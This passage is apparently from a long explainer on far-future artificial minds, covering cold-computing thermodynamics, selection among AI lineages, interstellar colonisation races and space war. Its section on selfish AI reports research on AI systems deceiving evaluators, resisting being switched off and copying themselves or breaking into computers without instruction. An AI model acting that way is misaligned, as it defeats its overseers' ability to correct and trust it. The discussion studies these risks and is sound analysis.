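The computation in the last row pauses for about 10¹⁷ years after each erased bit and continues long after the black holes have evaporated. Sandberg and colleagues regard the middle row as more realistic, because below about 10⁻⁸ K quantum effects cause more errors than heat does. The background radiation will reach that temperature in around 270 billion years. But the computation in the middle row would also take longer than the 10³⁷ years that Adams and Laughlin assume protons last.

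The date is also a problem because small stars will still be shining in 1.4 trillion years. Adams and Laughlin expect starlight, and later heat from dark matter, to outshine the radiation left over from the Big Bang. A civilisation that wanted surroundings at 10⁻³⁰ K would have to put out its stars, shield itself from them extremely well, or wait much longer.

### Does thinking early waste anything?

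Bennett and colleagues think the case for waiting overlooks their point that erasing a bit uses up negentropy, at a rate that doesn't depend on temperature. To find where the original argument goes wrong, they built a toy model with four parts:

- a memory tape that starts out blank and gradually fills with random bits, as the civilisation moves its computing errors onto it
- a store of energy that can do a great deal of work but can't absorb any entropy
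- an endless bath of heat, standing for the background radiation, which cools over time
- a machine that uses work from the store to blank the tape, and pushes the tape's entropy into the bath.

Waiting is beneficial in this model because entropy can only go into the bath, which is getting colder, and the energy needed to erase a bit is the Landauer limit at the bath's temperature. Sandberg confirmed that the summary of the informal argument was fair, although he and his co-authors didn't endorse the model itself.

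The weak point is the energy store. Real matter can absorb entropy. Suppose a civilisation has two lumps of matter at different temperatures. It can run an engine between them, use the work to blank the tape, and push the tape's entropy into the colder lump. This can continue until the temperatures are equal. If S is the entropy of the matter at the start and Sₘₐₓ is the most it could have with the same energy, the number of bits erased is

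(Sₘₐₓ − S) / (k ln 2)

The formula doesn't include the background temperature, so the civilisation gains nothing by doing this later. Hanson's post *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active* illustrates the disagreement with a charged battery or a tank of petrol. On the original account, the battery or tank would power vastly more computing steps if its owner saved it for a colder age.

Waiting does become worthwhile once all the civilisation's matter has reached the same temperature. The only difference left to exploit is then between that matter and the background. If the matter has heat capacity C and temperature T₁, and the background is at T₂, the civilisation can erase at most

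(C / k ln 2) × (T₁/T₂ − 1 − ln(T₁/T₂))

bits. Suppose the background's temperature halves ten times. A civilisation that uses up the difference after every halving gets about 0.31 units each time, where a unit is C/(k ln 2), and ends with 3. One that waits and uses the whole difference once gets about 1,016.

Bennett and colleagues add that even this civilisation could put off the wait. It could build a large insulated box and trap some of the background radiation inside. The trapped radiation is colder than the civilisation's exhausted matter, so an engine running between them could blank more tape and push the entropy into the box until their temperatures were equal. The civilisation could then build more boxes for as long as it could find the matter. They conclude that waiting makes sense only after a civilisation has taken control of all the matter it can reach, stopped every wasteful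 process in it, and brought it to equilibrium, perhaps after aeons of computing. A civilisation that sleeps while its stars burn hasn't met those conditions. The conclusion also applies to any other work that uses up negentropy, such as moving galaxies about for art.

This seems to settle the main theoretical point. Bennett and colleagues argue that a civilisation can think now without losing the later advantage of a cold background, as long as it keeps the waste heat inside its own matter, where a colder background will make that heat useful again. Sandberg and colleagues don't seem to have published a formal reply.

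Whether waiting would help in practice is less settled, because it depends on how well the civilisation can keep its heat in. Heat that leaks into today's sky carries away less entropy than the same heat would in a colder future sky, so a poorly insulated civilisation might still do better to postpone some of its thinking. Bennett and colleagues also say that their model treats the background as an endless heat bath, whereas real radiation thins out as space expands. If only a limited number of photons are within reach, both arguments could fail. They also point out that at 10⁻³⁰ K, even a photon mass far too small for present experiments to detect would start to matter.

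### If dark energy changes

The permanent minimum temperature exists only if dark energy stays constant. Results from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument have cast doubt on that but have not ruled it out. Those observations cover the past several billion years, and extending them a trillion years into the future requires a theory of what dark energy is. Many such theories exist.

| What dark energy does | Temperature of the background | Dyson's plan | Best time to think |
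|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | Levels off near 10⁻³⁰ K | Fails | Now, and again when it is cold |
| Fades away, and expansion continues | Falls without limit | Loses one obstacle of several | Now, and before the hardware decays |
| Reverses, and the universe collapses | Falls, then rises | Fails | Well before the collapse |
| Grows denser | Levels off, then rises | Fails | Before matter is torn apart |

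The second row, in which dark energy thins out as the universe grows, is the best case for long-lived minds. The temperature of the horizon would fall roughly as 1/t. Dyson's society cools more slowly, with p at most ½, so it would never reach the minimum temperature. Krauss and Starkman's other objections would still apply, including the broken alarm clocks and the finite memory.

A universe whose expansion stopped accelerating would be worse for aestivation, because acceleration cools the sky so quickly. If dark energy vanished today and matter alone governed the expansion, the background would take about 7 × 10²² years to reach 10⁻⁸ K, instead of 270 billion years. There would also be no lowest temperature to wait for. Sandberg and colleagues note that a civilisation that always does better by waiting longer would never use its energy, so it would need some other deadline, such as the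 decay of its protons.

In a collapsing universe, the background radiation heats up again. Dyson saw no way to survive the heat, apart from a slim hope that engineers might break the universe open so that part of it kept expanding. The physicist Frank Tipler was more hopeful. *The Beginning and the End* quotes a summary of his omega-point theory, in which a collapsing universe has a finite lifetime but unlimited memory, energy and computation steps. Minds there could live forever in subjective time by thinking faster and faster as the end approached. This would require machines that keep working at any temperature and density, in conditions where nobody knows the laws of physics.

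*Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009) concludes that life could not last indefinitely under most of the competing models of dark energy. If dark energy grows without limit, the end might come while stars are still shining. In that case, a civilisation that had stayed dormant while the universe was warm, to save energy for later, would never get to use it.

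## Would natural selection shape what artificial minds become?

Minds that can last for trillions of years or copy themselves across a galaxy have plenty of time to change, and natural selection could change them even if nobody intended it. Selection happens when some heritable variants survive or spread better than others, and it doesn't require DNA or living cells.

### Do software minds meet the conditions?

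In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, apply them to AI:

1. Variation: the individuals in a population differ.
2. Differential fitness: some variants survive and reproduce better than others.
3. Heredity: offspring resemble their parents in the traits that matter for survival and reproduction.

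Software minds would easily meet the second condition, since some programs run on millions of machines while others are deleted. They could meet the third so well that copying would produce no new variants. When a living cell copies its DNA, at most about one letter in ten billion comes out wrong, and those errors supply evolution with new variants. A computer with error-correcting codes could copy a mind with no errors.

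Variation would then have to come from elsewhere. Copies that lead different lives learn different things, owners edit them for different jobs, and rival developers start from different designs. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) reports experimental evidence that a language model can copy itself with heritable variation, and that selection makes it better at copying. Most of the mutations were in its code and were lethal, and a lineage that copied itself perfectly stopped evolving.

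But exact copying only stops change within a lineage. If a population already contains several types, the fitter ones still crowd out the others. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives a version of a classic theorem by the statistician Ronald Fisher that shows how fast this happens. If f is the rate at which each type reproduces and every copy is exact, then in each generation:

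change in average fitness = Var(f) / average f

The variance in fitness is never negative, so average fitness rises until only the fittest of the original types remain. Error correction therefore can't prevent selection among minds that differed from the start.

Boudry and Friederich point out two ways in which AI differs from the usual biological case. Developers borrow ideas from their rivals, so a useful trait can spread even if the lineage that invented it dies out. Developers may also redesign a new version from scratch, so it hardly resembles the last one. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Hendrycks thinks any similarity between successive versions is enough, even if nothing reproduces in the ordinary sense. Both papers accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they disagree about what follows.

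### How long would a small advantage take to matter?

Suppose a lineage starts at one part in a million of a population and grows one percentage point a year faster than the rest. To keep the sums simple, let the rest stay the same size. After t years, the lineage's size relative to the rest is 10⁻⁶ × 1.01ᵗ. The two are equal when

t = ln(10⁶) / ln(1.01) ≈ 1,400 years

| Years | Lineage's share of the population |
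|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 500 | 0.014% |
| 1,000 | 2% |
| 1,400 | 53% |
| 2,000 | 99.8% |

The lineage would seem like a minor oddity for the first thousand years, then take over in less time than has passed since the Roman Empire.

This calculation assumes that there is always room to grow. A kilogram of machinery that grew by 1% a year would reach the mass of the Sun in about 7,000 years. Expanding to other stars helps for a while, but nothing can travel faster than light, so the reachable volume grows at most with the cube of time, which is a yearly growth rate of 3/t after t years. After 300 years of expansion at the speed of light, that rate is 1%, and after a million years it is 0.0003%. A population that keeps growing faster than this has less and less matter and energy per member.

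Scarcity changes which traits spread. While there is plenty of room, the lineage that multiplies fastest increases its share. Once a region is full, a lineage can grow only by using less for each mind or by taking resources from others. If lineages can defend what they have, their shares may stay roughly as they were when the room ran out. Fast growth makes this more likely because it leaves less time for a small advantage to change the shares. At 10% a year, the kilogram of machinery would reach the Sun's mass in about 730 years, roughly half the time the lineage in the example needs to catch up.

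### The race at the frontier

Unclaimed resources remain at the edge of the settled region, and there the advantage goes to whoever arrives first. Hanson's "Burning the Cosmic Commons" works out what that would do to the colonists. Hanson calls their probes seeds and the places where they settle, such as stars, oases. A seed lands at an oasis and grows into a colony, which later launches seeds of its own. The number of successful offspring per colony is

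G = N / A

Here N is the number of seeds a colony launches, and A is the number it would have to launch for one to survive the flight. If a colony launches 1,000 seeds and one in a hundred survives, G is 10.

At the very front, speed matters more than spare offspring, so a lineage with a high G can fall behind one with a lower G. Suppose each seed flies 10 light-years at 10% of light speed, and each colony grows for 500 years before launching those 1,000 seeds. One generation takes 600 years, so the lineage advances at 1.7% of light speed. A second lineage launches after only 300 years, when each colony can produce just 100 seeds. Its G is only 1, but a generation takes 400 years, so it advances at 2.5% of light speed. After a million years it is more than 8,000 light-years ahead.

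Any lineage at the front with a G above 1 could speed up in this way by giving up some of its surplus, and those that did would become the new front. A lineage with a G below 1 would die out. The front is therefore stable only when G equals 1, meaning that on average only one of the seeds launched from an oasis founds a new colony.

The model also predicts that seeds would fly faster than the front moves, to make up for the time spent growing at each stop, and that they would be very tough. If a seed faces the same risk in every light-year, doubling its hardness, meaning how far it can penetrate the dangers of space, reduces A to its square root. A trillion plain seeds are then worth a million that are twice as hard, or a thousand that are four times as hard. A colony should therefore be willing to spend up to a million times as many resources on each seed that is twice as hard.

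Under the same assumption about risk, colonists would launch seeds only after their oasis's growth had begun to slow, because while it is still growing quickly, waiting a little longer lets them launch many more. Hanson suggests that if the first colonists already followed the winning strategy, they wouldn't leave the solar system in earnest until its economic growth slowed.

In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson describes the way of life that would result. Frontier colonists spend little on luxuries, because the same resources could make their oasis grow faster or their seeds fly sooner. They ignore what happens to the oasis after the seeds leave. Hanson doesn't try to predict their art or languages, and he thinks they could still be happy.

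Some colonists would fall behind through bad luck. Hanson expects them to chase the front instead of settling down, because they inherit the preferences of their frontier ancestors. But the best oases ahead would already be occupied. In his model, each generation of stragglers stays longer at its oasis, sends more seeds to the next region, and on average falls further behind. In the later account, they gamble on very fast trips and fight over newly occupied oases.

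### What the frontier model assumes

Besides the conditions described earlier, such as free colonists with varied values and technology that has stopped improving, Hanson assumes across the two papers that:

- useful resources are concentrated in oases with almost empty space between them
- the fastest way to cover a great distance is to stop often and build more seeds
- invading a settled oasis usually costs more than it brings in
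- colonists care about the average result of a gamble, not how risky it is
- the race lasts long enough for slower strategies to disappear from the front.

The effect of selection depends heavily on the assumption that colonists stop often. The far side of the Milky Way is about 75,000 light-years from Earth, so colonists moving in 10-light-year hops would take 7,500 generations to reach it. With the direct flights that Armstrong and Sandberg prefer, colonists could settle a galaxy in two or three generations. Selection would then have very few generations in which to act, and the frontier would mostly reflect the choices of whoever launched the first probes.

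Even if every assumption holds, frontier colonists may be a small minority. Hanson notes that most of the colonised volume will eventually lie far behind the front, where he admits his model is less complete. Colonists with different preferences could follow in a second, slower wave and use what the first left behind. If the second wave started from the same place at 79% of the speed, it would cover about half the volume of the first. Hanson gives at least a 5% chance that the assumptions, taken together, will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants.

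### Work, wages and play

In a crowded region, competition might make life hard for a different reason. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson imagines an economy run by brain emulations, or "ems", and argues that their wages would fall close to the cost of keeping them running. Suppose a computer that can run an em costs ten dollars an hour, the rough rental price given earlier, and an em lawyer earns fifty. Anyone who makes another copy of the lawyer can gain forty dollars an hour, so people will keep making copies until there are so many lawyers that the wage is close to ten dollars.

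Hanson expects most ems to be copies of a few hundred highly productive humans and to spend most of their waking hours working. He doesn't think this has to be miserable, because a pleasant virtual home takes little computing compared with running a mind, and an em never has to feel hungry or ill. But the forecast depends on unrestricted copying. If ems or governments could limit the number of copies, wages could stay well above the cost of hardware.

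Nick Bostrom was more worried about what such competition might do to the minds themselves. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), he asks what happens if the activities that make life worth living no longer help anyone to compete. Humour, art and play may have survived in humans partly because they show off abilities that are hard to fake. An artificial mind could show its abilities more easily, perhaps by letting a customer test it. Minds that worked all the time could then grow faster than those that took time off.

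In his other, more extreme scenario, emulations replace parts of themselves with standard modules that do the same job better, and buy more and more of their thinking from specialists. In the end, the economy may contain extremely complex and intelligent systems but no conscious beings. Bostrom presented this as a possibility, not a forecast, and thought that preventing it might take a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. Whether it could happen depends on whether the most efficient way to organise thinking also produces consciousness, which nobody yet knows.

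Play is easier to assess because it takes time and energy. A patient mind that valued play could work as hard as its rivals while they competed and play afterwards. This strategy would protect play if the competition ended, for instance because every region was full and well defended. It would not help at Hanson's frontier, where competition continues until the colonists run out of places to go.

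### Copies that die for one another

Selection doesn't always favour individuals who look after themselves. Biologists explain much self-sacrifice among relatives with Hamilton's rule, which says that a gene for helping can spread if

rb > c

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the relative, and r is how closely they are related. For full siblings r is ½, so dying for siblings pays, in evolutionary terms, only if it saves more than two of them. Two identical copies of a mind are as closely related as possible, with an r of 1. By the same arithmetic, a copy's death pays whenever it saves more than one other copy.

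In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman argues that evolutionary pressures would favour groups of related emulations whose members were willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. For example, a group might train one emulation for a difficult job, make a thousand copies to do it, and then delete them to free up the hardware. A group whose members accept this can use its computers more flexibly than one whose members all insist on surviving, and it also has soldiers who aren't afraid to die.

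Being copies of one another wouldn't by itself make minds willing to be deleted. A copied human might well fear death as much as the original did, and copies that live apart develop separate memories and interests. Shulman's argument requires a mind that cares more about the group's goals than about its own survival. If even a few such minds existed, a group could make any number of copies of them. Shulman thought these groups could be dangerous to outsiders because they would be so capable and well coordinated. Strong selection could therefore produce minds that are selfless towards their own copies but ruthless towards everyone else. Shulman also thought such groups might help to solve global coordination problems.

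### Would competition breed selfish AI?

Hendrycks thinks this kind of pressure is already beginning to act on AI. He argues that competition between companies and between militaries may make natural selection a dominant force in AI development, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. By "selfish" he means behaviour that spreads an AI's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the AI intends it.

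Hendrycks's examples are fairly mundane. An AI told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will tend to make more money. An AI deeply embedded in a company's daily work is harder to switch off. An AI that only appears useful may sell as well as one that is. Owners keep and copy whatever succeeds, and once AI systems design their own successors, millions of generations could pass within a human lifetime. If some developers build unselfish AI, he argues, others will build less unselfish versions that outcompete it.

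Boudry and Friederich accept that Lewontin's conditions hold but reject Hendrycks's conclusion. Dog breeding also meets those conditions, and breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by removing the aggressive ones. They argue that Hendrycks's conclusion follows only if selection is blind, meaning that no intelligent agent decides what reproduces. At present, people decide which AI systems to train, release and withdraw, so AI is closer to a domesticated animal than a wild one. They add that domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since people have bred dogs to fight and an army could develop lethal AI on purpose.

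*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly argues that selection for usefulness makes AI sycophantic rather than domineering, and that the real danger is AI that agrees with people's unrealistic beliefs.

### How much control does a breeder have?

The Price equation shows what the two sides disagree about. Let z be any trait, f an AI's fitness and f̄ the average fitness. In one generation:

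change in average z = Cov(f/f̄, z) + average of (z′ − z)

The first term measures selection, and it is positive if systems with more of the trait leave more descendants. In the second term, z′ is the expected value of the trait in a system's descendants, and the average gives more weight to systems with more descendants. Designers can affect this second term by changing the trait between one version and the next.

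Suppose half of all AI systems deceive their users, and these systems get 10% more copies than honest ones. Selection alone would raise their share to 52.4% in one generation. If developers catch and correct one in twenty of the deceptive copies, the share instead falls to 49.8% and eventually settles at 45%. If they correct more than one in eleven, they remove deception faster than its copying advantage can spread it, and it dies out.

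It is difficult to breed out a trait that consists of hiding from the breeders. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI that hides its selfish aims must already have some, so its selfishness still needs an explanation. Harris's model suggests that deception could evolve without a selfish AI to start with. In the model, humans decide how much computing power each AI's descendants get, but the AI systems design the descendants. If deceiving human evaluators adds to a system's fitness on top of its real ability, selection favours both ability and deception, because a design that happens to mislead its evaluators will receive more resources.

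Harris's result is a warning about one kind of breeding, and it comes from a simple model in which AI systems don't communicate and can't adapt their designs to how people behave. Selection doesn't have to increase fitness in this model, because an AI might design worse successors generation after generation. Harris proves that fitness reaches the highest level available by assuming that it has an upper limit and that every AI has at least some fixed chance of producing a locked copy of itself. He suggests judging AI systems by their results on well-defined tasks, where there is no human evaluator to deceive.

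### Breeders and ecosystems

In 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warned in *Evolvable AI* that AI capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. An ecosystem example is Tierra, a computer world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved there, then parasites of those parasites, although nobody had selected for either.

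In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes objections to comparing AI development with domestication. Farmers breed cattle for milk and maize for bigger cobs, and neither trait makes the breed harder to control, but developers select AI for intelligence, which humans rely on to stay in charge. And once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, anyone can copy and modify the model.

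Boudry replies that chess programs now play far better than humans but are no harder to control. That is a weak comparison, since a chess program can only play chess. He has a better answer about open models, which is that thousands of people breeding for different purposes are still breeders, and their different aims make it less likely that all AI will converge on a single selfish type. He also argues that some supposed steps towards an open ecosystem are still breeding. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for instance, is a system of coding agents that rewrite themselves, but its human designers chose the tests that largely determine which agents have offspring.

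In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that breeding itself can go wrong. Developers of very complex systems can test only the systems' behavior, and those tests may miss a rare catastrophic failure. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. They concede that this isn't yet a result of evolution, but it does suggest that AI could "go feral", Boudry and Friederich's term for reproducing without human supervision.

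Everyone in this exchange thinks feral AI would be dangerous. Boudry even expects some to appear eventually, and agrees that failed attempts to wipe it out would favour the strains best at escaping, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. He thinks the result would be a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with well-behaved AI helping the defenders. Müller and colleagues want to prevent the contest from starting. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they recommend that humans have centralised, "absolute and complete" control over AI reproduction. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators would first need a way to measure when a system has become evolvable enough to require such control.

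### Which premise decides the dispute?

Both sides accept Lewontin's conditions, and neither denies that blind selection is dangerous. The dispute depends on whether anyone will control which minds reproduce. For the AI of 2026, Boudry and Friederich seem to have the stronger argument, because people still make most of those decisions, though Harris gives a good reason to worry about what they reward by mistake.

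Their argument is much less reassuring over very long spans, because the control has to last. If it had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing each year, it would more likely than not fail within 700 years. A failure might be small and easy to reverse, but anything that escaped might have centuries to spread.

Boudry and Friederich add that AI outside human control wouldn't necessarily evolve blindly, since intelligent systems could plan their own evolution. But planning doesn't remove selection when there are several independent lineages. Even if each designed its descendants carefully, those whose plans led to faster growth would still become more common. Planning could stop that only if it covered the whole population, either because one lineage was in charge or because the lineages agreed on limits and kept to them.

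## What could limit competition between artificial civilisations?

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi identifies three things that could relieve selection pressure: a world government, strong agreements between independent powers, or a defensive advantage so great that nobody has to keep up with their rivals. Without at least one of them, he finds it hard to see how anyone could avoid what he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition pushes the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen.

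Such a future could still turn out well. Assadi leaves out compromises, in which nobody gets exactly what they wanted, and competition that someone set up on purpose, such as elections.

His main historical example is the rise of farming. Farmers got more food from the same area of land than hunter-gatherers did, so they could support larger populations and tended to win when the two groups fought over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the people they displaced. Most people would probably have refused the change, but nobody in the Stone Age could have organised a worldwide refusal.

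Digital minds could go through something similar if small changes that made them better workers also altered their goals. Even if the competition later stopped, the minds in charge would choose a future using values that competition had already shaped. Assadi thinks modern experience makes this seem less likely than it is. Technology now changes so fast that the institutions best suited to one period have no time to take over before the next begins, but they will have time if invention slows down.

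### Three possible ways out

A world government could ban practices that help one group compete but harm everyone in the long run. Countries might form one voluntarily, or a single country might conquer the rest after a burst of growth. Assadi notes that the Industrial Revolution took Britain from about 1% of the world economy to about 15%, and that a similar jump could take a country from 15% to 95%. But no state has ever ruled the whole world, and even one that lasted a million years would cover at most a thousandth of the time left for complex life on Earth. A world government could also become a tyranny, with no outside rivals to show its subjects a better way to live.

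Independent powers can sometimes restrain themselves without a government. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited licences, divided the sea into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. They policed the system themselves. Rival states find this harder, partly because each hides its strength and partly because neither can guarantee that it will keep a deal in the future. Suppose two countries agree that the first has a 60% chance of winning a war, so they give it 60% of the disputed land. The land makes the first country stronger, so it can later demand more.

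Artificial minds might overcome this by jointly building robots to enforce the treaty, or by showing each other their code. Assadi isn't convinced. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote software for inspecting nuclear warheads, with code that looked correct but was designed to give false results. The winning program could accept an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead. A mind that was trained rather than written line by line may also understand its own code no better than people understand their brains.

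The third way to escape competition does not require cooperation. A civilisation that nobody could successfully attack could keep its way of life regardless of how many competitors it had. Hunter-gatherers on remote islands, such as the Andamanese in the Indian Ocean, could do the same before ocean-going ships could reach them, however many farmers there were elsewhere.

### Putting a number on it

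If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of the three conditions, its probability must be at least:

P(no world government) × P(no strong agreements, given no government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

With made-up values of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6, this comes to 0.294, or about 29%. Assadi calls the result a lower bound because meeting a condition makes escape possible but doesn't guarantee it. For instance, a world government might let the competition continue. The bound fails if a civilisation could escape without meeting any of the three conditions, perhaps because the most competitive way of life happened to be one that people wanted.

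The calculation also assumes that humanity neither dies out nor loses control to AI. A 20% chance that either happens first would lower the 29% to about 24%. This adjustment makes sense for Assadi's question of whether humanity will choose, but less sense for artificial minds in general, because rival AI systems that had taken over would still need a government, agreements or strong defences to stop competing.

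Putting the minimum below 1% requires being more than 99% sure that at least one of the three conditions will hold. Being 79% sure of each, given that the earlier ones had failed, would be enough. But the failures may be linked. Between stars, the signal delays that would cripple a government would also make a treaty hard to monitor, though the long distances might help defenders.

### How much would a race for territory waste?

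Even if no civilisation could take a star from another, civilisations might still race to reach unclaimed stars, which nobody defends. In Hanson's model of many short hops, selection favours colonists who put nearly all their resources into the next launch. Hanson doesn't estimate what share of the total resources would be lost, though the title of his paper, "Burning the Cosmic Commons", suggests enormous waste.

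A race to colonise the galaxy could waste very little. Colonists who used all of a Sun-like star's light throughout a 4.5-million-year race would use less than 0.05% of the light the star gives off in its life, and less than a millionth of its mass. The waste becomes serious only if they can turn matter into energy much faster than stars do.

Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, allowed his colonists to do exactly that and still found that speed would use up few of the resources within reach. They convert matter completely into energy and launch directly at distant targets. If they make a fraction f of their matter into probes and use the rest to power the launch, the probes' speed is:

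v = c√(1 − f²)

The probes also need braking fuel. This table combines the two costs, assuming a perfect braking rocket and no dust.

| Cruising speed | Matter used per kilogram delivered | Time to travel 100,000 light-years |
|---|---|---|
| 86.6% of light speed | 7.5 kg | 115,470 years |
| 99.5% | 200 kg | 100,504 years |
| 99.995% | 20,000 kg | 100,005 years |

Going from the second row to the third costs a hundred times as much and saves 500 years out of 100,000. Dust and radiation would probably stop colonists from going that fast anyway. By Sandberg's formula, matter equal to the Sun's mass could send about 54,000 tonnes of probes to each of the 10²² stars in the reachable universe at 96% of light speed. (His printed figure is ten times lower, which would still be plenty.)

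If two groups start from the same place and know each other's plans, the richer one wins everything, because it can send a slightly faster probe to every target its rival chooses. A poorer group needs surprise or a better plan. In one of Sandberg's examples, the leading group reaches a destination 200 light-years away in 240 years by heading straight there. Its rival would take 361 years by the same method, but if it first spends a few years gathering resources from nearby stars, it can launch much faster probes and arrive after 214 years. The leader could have done this too, so the example mostly shows that leaving immediately is a mistake.

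Sandberg finds that races use few resources, but he allows two exceptions. Colonists might have to launch vast numbers of probes to get one through the dust. Rivals who had all reached the same top speed might also keep adding probes to improve their chances of arriving first.

A standard economic model of contests shows how much rivals could waste in a race for a galaxy. In the model, each rival's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If two equal rivals each try to end up with as much as possible, each spends a quarter of what the galaxy is worth, so together they waste half its value. Ten rivals would waste 90% of it. But the model assumes that spending more always improves a rival's odds. If a few dozen probes make arrival nearly certain and nobody can go any faster, there is little reason to send more.

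### Do the greedy win?

In a 2012 post on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium, Carl Shulman imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start to expand at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill the stars with happy lives, while the Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible. He argued that the Eudaimonians would gain almost exactly as much territory, because they could expand like Locusts until they reached the farthest accessible galaxies, and only then start creating happy lives.

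The Eudaimonians' probes would have to carry instructions for what to do afterwards. Shulman guessed that these might take up a billionth of a probe's data and slow it by a trillionth, since most of its mass would be engines and machinery. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, and chance differences in the distances between stars would matter far more.

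In an endless universe, even that handicap would eventually decide the outcome, because the faster probes would surround the slower ones and take everything beyond them. The expansion of space prevents this by limiting how far anyone can go. It also gives the Eudaimonians a reason to stop racing, since they would gain nothing by burning up the last stars they reach.

Hanson commented that the plan could work but would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Another commenter replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human. This seems right, provided that the program stays the same for billions of years. The bigger limitation is that Shulman's argument is about how territory is divided, while the amount of waste depends on what the race requires. He accepts that the Eudaimonians would join in wasteful projects early on if doing so noticeably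 increased their speed.

*The strategy-stealing assumption* generalises the same idea by supposing that humans could match any strategy an AI with bad goals and similar resources could use to gain long-run influence. If so, humans who control 99% of the world's resources should end up with about 99% of the influence.

Copying a rival's strategy works best when one side's loss is always the other's gain. It can fail when both sides could lose, because a reckless civilisation can make threats that a careful one can't. Suppose a war over a galaxy has a 40% chance of ruining it and gives each side a 30% chance of winning it intact. Both sides value their own victory at 1. The reckless side values nothing else, but the careful side values the galaxy at 0.7 in its rival's hands, because somebody would still be living there. For the reckless side, war is worth 0.3 and giving way is worth nothing,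 so it would rather fight. For the careful side, war is worth 0.51 and giving way is worth 0.7, so it gives way even if it has the same resources as its rival.

### Does distance bring peace or war?

In a 2018 article for Nautilus, the philosopher Torres argued that colonising space could make it more likely that humanity's descendants would be wiped out. The argument draws on the political scientist Daniel Deudney's book *Dark Skies*, which was then still to come, and runs roughly as follows:

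1. Colonies drift apart. Different environments, technological changes to minds and bodies, and separate cultures produce beings who can barely understand one another.
2. They stop trusting one another. A colony that builds defences looks to its neighbour like one preparing an attack, so the neighbour arms itself too. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma.
3. No government can step in. A ship travelling to the star Gliese 581 at a quarter of light speed would take about 80 years, and news of its arrival would take another 20 to get back.
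4. Deterrence fails. With billions of civilisations about, the victim of an attack may not know whom to punish. A civilisation might then strike first simply because its neighbour could become dangerous later.

In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres in the journal *Futures*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that aggression and territorial behaviour are products of natural selection, which post-biological beings will have left behind. This is his weakest point, because minds without biology can still meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. He relies on that possibility himself later in the paper, when he predicts that an AI devoted to making spaceships would leave more descendants than one devoted to making paperclips.

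Ćirković's argument about the practicalities of war is better. An invading fleet would be far from its supplies, while the defenders would know the area and could concentrate their forces. If the defenders were losing, they could destroy whatever the invaders had come for, apart from the star itself. As long as the galaxy had billions of undefended stars, it would be easier to take one of those. Ćirković makes an exception for contact between civilisations with very unequal technology, but thinks that unlikely among humanity's descendants.

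He also objects to Torres's talk of weapons that could destroy a galaxy. Scattering the stars of the Milky Way would take about 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, the energy released by converting more than 3,000 Suns entirely into energy, and would last tens of millions of years. But an attacker could blow apart planets instead, which takes about 2.5 × 10³² joules for one the size of Earth. Destroying one such planet for each of the galaxy's 250 billion stars would take the energy in less than a thousandth of the Sun's mass, ignoring losses on the way.

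Ćirković is right that the effect of distance is a matter of degree. Messages take minutes or hours within the solar system, and the delays of years between nearby stars are not much longer than those some ancient empires coped with. Torres's argument applies best to colonies thousands of light-years apart, which are also the hardest to attack. Ćirković adds that if diversity leads to war, it should be more dangerous on Earth, where enemies live close together. He finds that conclusion repugnant because it seems to justify suppressing diversity everywhere.

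In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill considers the opposite possibility to Torres's, that star systems might be strongly defence-dominant, meaning much easier to hold than to take. Past defensive advantages, such as castles and trenches, lasted only until someone invented a way round them. At technological maturity, no such inventions would remain to be made, so whoever got a star system first could keep it, sell it or give it away.

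Easily defended star systems would satisfy Assadi's third condition, but only once all of them had been claimed. Until then, strong defences make the race more intense, because whoever claims a system first can keep it. A "finders keepers" rule would favour whoever was most powerful when settlement began, and an auction would favour the richest. MacAskill says only that star systems might be this easy to defend.

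### Which physical facts would decide it?

How hard an attack is depends largely on whether the attacker wants to capture a system or destroy it. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes an essay on why capture is hard. An invasion ship must carry fuel for braking, which takes extra energy to launch. A projectile doesn't need to brake, and at 86.6% of light speed each kilogram of it carries as much kinetic energy as 21 million tonnes of TNT release.

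If the defenders can see the launch, their warning time is D(1/v − 1/c), where D is the distance, v is the weapon's speed and c is the speed of light.

| Weapon | Warning from 10 light-years away | Warning from the Andromeda galaxy |
|---|---|---|
| Laser | None | None |
| Projectile at 99.995% of light speed | 4 hours | 125 years |
| Projectile at 99.5% | 18 days | 12,600 years |
| Projectile at 86.6% | 1.5 years | 390,000 years |

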